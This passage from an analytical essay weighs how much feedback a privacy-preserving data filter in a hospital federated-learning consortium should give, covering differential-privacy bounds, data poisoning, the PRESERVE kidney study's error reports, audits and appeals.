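The next table gives an upper bound on the gap between the final model's measured and true accuracy. The bound holds with 95% probability and comes from the counting argument that Blum and Hardt also use. The last column shows how much noise the filter would have to add to the number of misdiagnosed patients to keep the total epsilon at 2. The noise figures for 120 and 500 verdicts allow a δ of one in a million.

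| Answers in total | Largest gap in accuracy | Average noise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 yes-or-no verdicts | 3 points | 10 patients |
| 120 yes-or-no verdicts | 7 points | 31 patients |
| 500 yes-or-no verdicts | 13 points | 63 patients |
| 20 scores to three decimals | 8 points | 10 patients |

After 500 verdicts, a model's measured accuracy could exceed its true accuracy by at most 13 points, so a model that seems 90% accurate could be only 77% accurate. An attacker who could submit predictions directly and combine random guesses by majority vote would gain less, about 1.4 points from 20 verdicts and 7 from 500. A hospital that submits training data has much less control over the model's predictions, and honest competitors on Kaggle showed very little overfitting.

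The scores have a higher limit than the verdicts because each score conveys more information. Rounding the scores to one decimal would lower their limit from 8 points to 5. But they would then change in steps of ten percentage points, so a hospital could rarely tell whether a correction had helped.

Scores and verdicts need the same amount of noise, because in both cases the filter adds it to the number of misdiagnosed patients. Turning the noisy number into a verdict does not strengthen the formal privacy guarantee for those patients, but it gives a poisoner less information. Noise that shifts the count by ten patients on average changes the measured accuracy by only 0.1 points, which is too little to hinder a poisoner much. The consortium therefore needs noise to protect patients and coarse verdicts to limit overfitting.

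An epsilon of 2 limits what an attacker can conclude. Suppose a hospital thinks there is an even chance that Mrs Jones is among the validation patients. Under Fu and colleagues' definition, with δ at zero, the answers can be at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely with her record as without it. The odds can therefore rise from 1:1 to at most 7.4:1, so the probability can rise to at most 88%. It can also fall to no less than 12%. If the hospital had started at 10%, it could reach at most 45%.

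The 88% limit applies if Mrs Jones has only one record. If two hospitals had each set aside a record of hers, the limit would rise to 98%. *On Privacy and Personalization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) also assumes one record per person when organisations train a model jointly, and notes that people with several records may need extra protection. The noise doesn't protect the patients in the training pool.

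### Protecting a patient or a whole hospital

*Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server* (2021) argues that when organisations train a model together, protecting each record is more suitable than protecting each organisation's whole dataset. Its example is a patient who trusts her own hospital but may not trust the others. Record-level protection hides her data from them, but not secrets the hospital itself may have, such as how ill its patients are or which services it offers.

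Differential privacy limits the effect of any one record, so it may not hide a fact about a hospital that reflects thousands of records. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024) illustrates this with noise added to every record, which obscures each value but largely cancels out in the average. If the cancer centre added noise with a standard deviation of 100,000 to each of its 5,000 platelet counts, no single count would be reliable. But the noise in the average would have a standard deviation of only about 1,400, so the centre's true average of 150,000 would still be easy to distinguish from the usual 250,000.

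Hiding a hospital takes far more noise than hiding one patient. Suppose the filter counts how many of the 100,000 pooled patients have low platelets and releases the result once, with an epsilon of 2. Hiding one patient takes noise averaging half a patient, while hiding a hospital's 5,000 patients takes noise averaging 2,500. If the filter released 20 such counts on the same total budget, hiding the hospital would take noise averaging 50,000 in each count, half the pool. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* makes the general point that this kind of group protection is usually practical only for groups that are small compared with the dataset.

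*Systematic data quality assessment of electronic health record data* (Razzaghi, Davies and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of what hospitals can learn about one another. It describes PRESERVE, a study of chronic kidney disease in children that combined records from 15 American health systems. At one system, 17% of the potential patients had at least one kidney-function result below 50, while at another 43% did. For a system of median size, with about 9,000 patients, that is a difference of about 2,400 people, too large to be concealed by noise meant to hide one patient.

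The study's reports numbered the systems instead of naming them, so that each could compare itself with the rest. But in a group of 15, staff might recognise a system from its size or specialty. *Attribute Privacy* (2020) warns that facts about whole datasets can reveal trade secrets even when differential privacy protects each person. To protect such facts, a consortium would have to release fewer comparisons or accept much noisier ones.

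### What honest hospitals do with feedback

PRESERVE is also the best evidence that detailed feedback helps. Its coordinating centre checked the data twice before the analysis. The first check ran inside each health system, returned only totals and found 115 problems. The second used individual records collected at the centre and found 157. The centre then gave each system a private list of the problems in its data, ranked by urgency.

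One system seemed to have too many patients with poor kidney function. The same report also showed too many low heights. The formula for kidney function uses height, so the centre suspected a unit conversion error or a fault in the program that extracted the data. Another system had entered 9999 for missing laboratory results. Razzaghi and colleagues report that corrections like these saved two institutions from exclusion and resolved 123 other gaps. All 15 systems had already passed the standard checks of PCORnet, the research network they belong to, so with only a general accept-or-reject verdict, they would have been accepted and not learned of these errors.

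Other research networks have had similar experiences:

- *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* (2026) describes a group of laboratories that received a query whenever a coordinator noticed a discrepancy. Queries fell over four stages, even after allowing for the smaller number of subjects, and the laboratories answered them faster.
- *Lessons learned from over a decade of data audits* reports that auditors compared research data from ten HIV clinics in Latin America with patients' charts. They returned to four of the more error-prone clinics, where agreement had improved by 8 to 9 percentage points.
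- *Building a collaborative ecosystem across the IDeA-CTR networks* (2025) describes report cards for sites that contributed to a national COVID-19 database. Its 11 sites used three different data formats, which gives some idea of how easily an honest contributor can make a conversion error.

None of these networks compared giving feedback with giving none. Auditors revisited clinics that had done badly the first time, so some would probably have improved by chance. Still, a clinic that fixes a wrong unit does so because it learned of the error.

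### Full reports from checks on the submission alone

A hospital can receive a detailed report without any risk to the others if the report depends only on the data that hospital submitted. *Privacy-Preserving Data Quality Assessment for Time-Series IoT Sensors* (Chakraborty, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a system like this for city sensors, the published system most similar to the hospitals' filter. An enclave checks a dataset that the assessor never sees and returns an encrypted report to the owner. The checks use the dataset, a description of its format and settings for that kind of data, but no other contributor's data.

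One score measures how regularly a sensor reports. The program finds the most common gap between readings and expresses each gap's difference from it as a fraction, d. A gap is good if d is at most 0.5. The score is

Σ(1 − 2d) over good gaps / (number of good gaps + Σ2d over bad gaps).

Gaps of 10, 10, 10, 12 and 30 minutes have d values of 0, 0, 0, 0.2 and 2, so the score is 3.6/8, or 0.45. The consortium can report a score like this to any number of decimals without revealing anything about anybody else, and needn't count it against a privacy budget.

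Such a check could catch blood sugar recorded in the wrong unit. A level of 99 milligrams per decilitre is 5.5 in the other common unit, millimoles per litre. A public rule could require a batch's median to lie between 60 and 300, and the report could name the column and suggest the likely cause. Each hospital could even run the check before sending anything. According to *Evaluating Foundational Data Quality in the National Patient-Centered Clinical Research Network (PCORnet®)*, PCORnet's coordinating centre packaged its checks so that members could produce the reports themselves.

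PCORnet also separates checks that a member must pass from checks whose result it may explain. The consortium could do the same. A cancer centre could then explain a result by stating that it treats many people with low platelets, without showing anyone a record. Someone would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

Such checks can't detect values that are plausible but wrong, so a batch with believable blood values and the wrong diagnoses would pass. Chakraborty and colleagues leave out accuracy because measuring it would require a reference dataset.

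### Verdicts at the end of a round

The consortium could hold back verdicts that depend on hidden data until every hospital has sent its batches for the round. In the platelet search, six verdicts in a row narrowed a range of 760,000 to about 11,900. If the hospital has to send all six batches before it gets any verdicts, it can do no better than space its test values evenly, which leaves a range of about 109,000. With two rounds of three batches, it could narrow the range to 47,500.

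This works only if each batch gets a single verdict. A hospital that received a verdict for each of its 5,000 records could space the records about 150 apart and find the cut-off in one round. Two hospitals could also share their results.

Delaying the verdicts doesn't stop membership inference, because a hospital can send one well-chosen submission and wait for the verdict. Delay also doesn't lower the accuracy limits in the table, which apply even if the hospitals ignore the verdicts.

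The harm to honest hospitals is probably small. They would wait somewhat longer to correct a mistake, but PRESERVE also reported problems in two rounds, and its members still fixed many of them. A consortium that gave only one verdict, at the end, would save more of its budget but leave no time for corrections.

A rejection that gives a reason would be more useful than one that doesn't. If each of 20 answers could be an acceptance or one of seven reasons for rejection, the accuracy limit would rise from 3 points to about 5. Privacy loss could also rise, because some reasons might depend on other hospitals' records. Reasons that come from the public checks have neither effect.

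### Appeals and independent review

A filter that compares hospitals with one another will sometimes reject good data. *SafeNet* filters out models that perform badly on validation data pooled from all the owners, but acknowledges that such a model may come from either a poisoner or an owner whose data isn't representative. The cancer centre could be an owner of the second kind, and resubmitting the same records wouldn't help it.

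An independent auditor could visit the centre and compare a sample of the rejected records with patients' charts, as the auditors of the HIV clinics did. The consortium would need legal permission for this, but the auditor would see only the centre's patients. Whether the records match the charts depends only on the centre's own data, so the result reveals nothing about the other hospitals.

A sample can miss fraud. If 5% of the records were false, an auditor who checked 100 at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% were false, the chance would be 63%. A hostile hospital might also forge charts, or send genuine records of carefully chosen patients. The auditor could confirm that the chosen patients' records were real, but couldn't tell whether they would harm the model. The consortium should therefore keep limiting a hospital's share of the data even after a successful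 appeal.

*PoCQ* (2026) deals with unfair rejection in a form of federated learning where participants judge one another's models and several may conspire to give an honest participant a bad rating. Participants must publish their evidence, which others recalculate to expose false accusations. An attested filter has less need for this because all the hospitals have approved its program, but a second program inside the enclave could recalculate a disputed verdict to catch software faults. It should use the same version of the reference data and the same noise, and report only whether the original calculation was correct. Otherwise, each appeal would give the hospital another verdict to learn from.

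### Silence or informative feedback

Some consortia may prefer to give no verdicts on checks that use hidden data. A poisoner would then have to guess which version of its data had passed, and no verdict could expose another hospital's patients. Honest hospitals would still get full reports from the public checks. If poison got through, the system designed by Gu and colleagues could trace it to its contributor using stored fingerprints, which are meant to be impossible to turn back into the original records.

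The best reply is that silent rejection could harm hospitals like the cancer centre, where the platelet filter would reject 37% of genuine records. The centre wouldn't know to appeal, and doctors might use the model on kinds of patients barely represented in its training data. PRESERVE might have lost two institutions in this way.

Withholding verdicts also leaves some of the leak open. *CoLA* (2026) studies attackers who try to work out which records a selection step kept. In one scenario, the attacker knows only the selection method or the approximate share of records kept. In another, the selection is completely hidden and the attacker relies on the trained model. A hospital that has reviewed the filter's code would know the method. It would learn less from the model than from a verdict, and usually too late to adjust its data for that training run, so withholding verdicts slows a poisoner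 more than it protects patients.

The argument for informative feedback is that honest mistakes are common. PRESERVE found 272 problems in two rounds among systems that had already passed a standard check, and nothing suggests that any were deliberate. A consortium that withholds explanations to hinder a hypothetical attacker may train on fewer and worse records.

But all this evidence comes from networks where coordinators or auditors could read at least some of the data, and the researchers weren't testing hostile contributors. A hospital could also check its own data to find many of the mistakes that PRESERVE found, such as missing years, repeated measurements and a placeholder of 9999. These mistakes are a reason to provide detailed reports, but they don't show that the reports need to draw on other hospitals' records.

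Some problems, such as an unusual number of patients who qualify for a study, do need a comparison. For these, I think a bare verdict at the end of a round is worth giving, as long as a rejected hospital can ask for an audit. With one noisy verdict per hospital, the accuracy limit is 3 points, and a 50% suspicion about a validation patient can rise to at most 88%. That may still be too high for a disease that carries a stigma. Halving the total epsilon to 1 would lower that maximum to 73% and double the average noise to 20 patients, which is only 0.2 points of accuracy.
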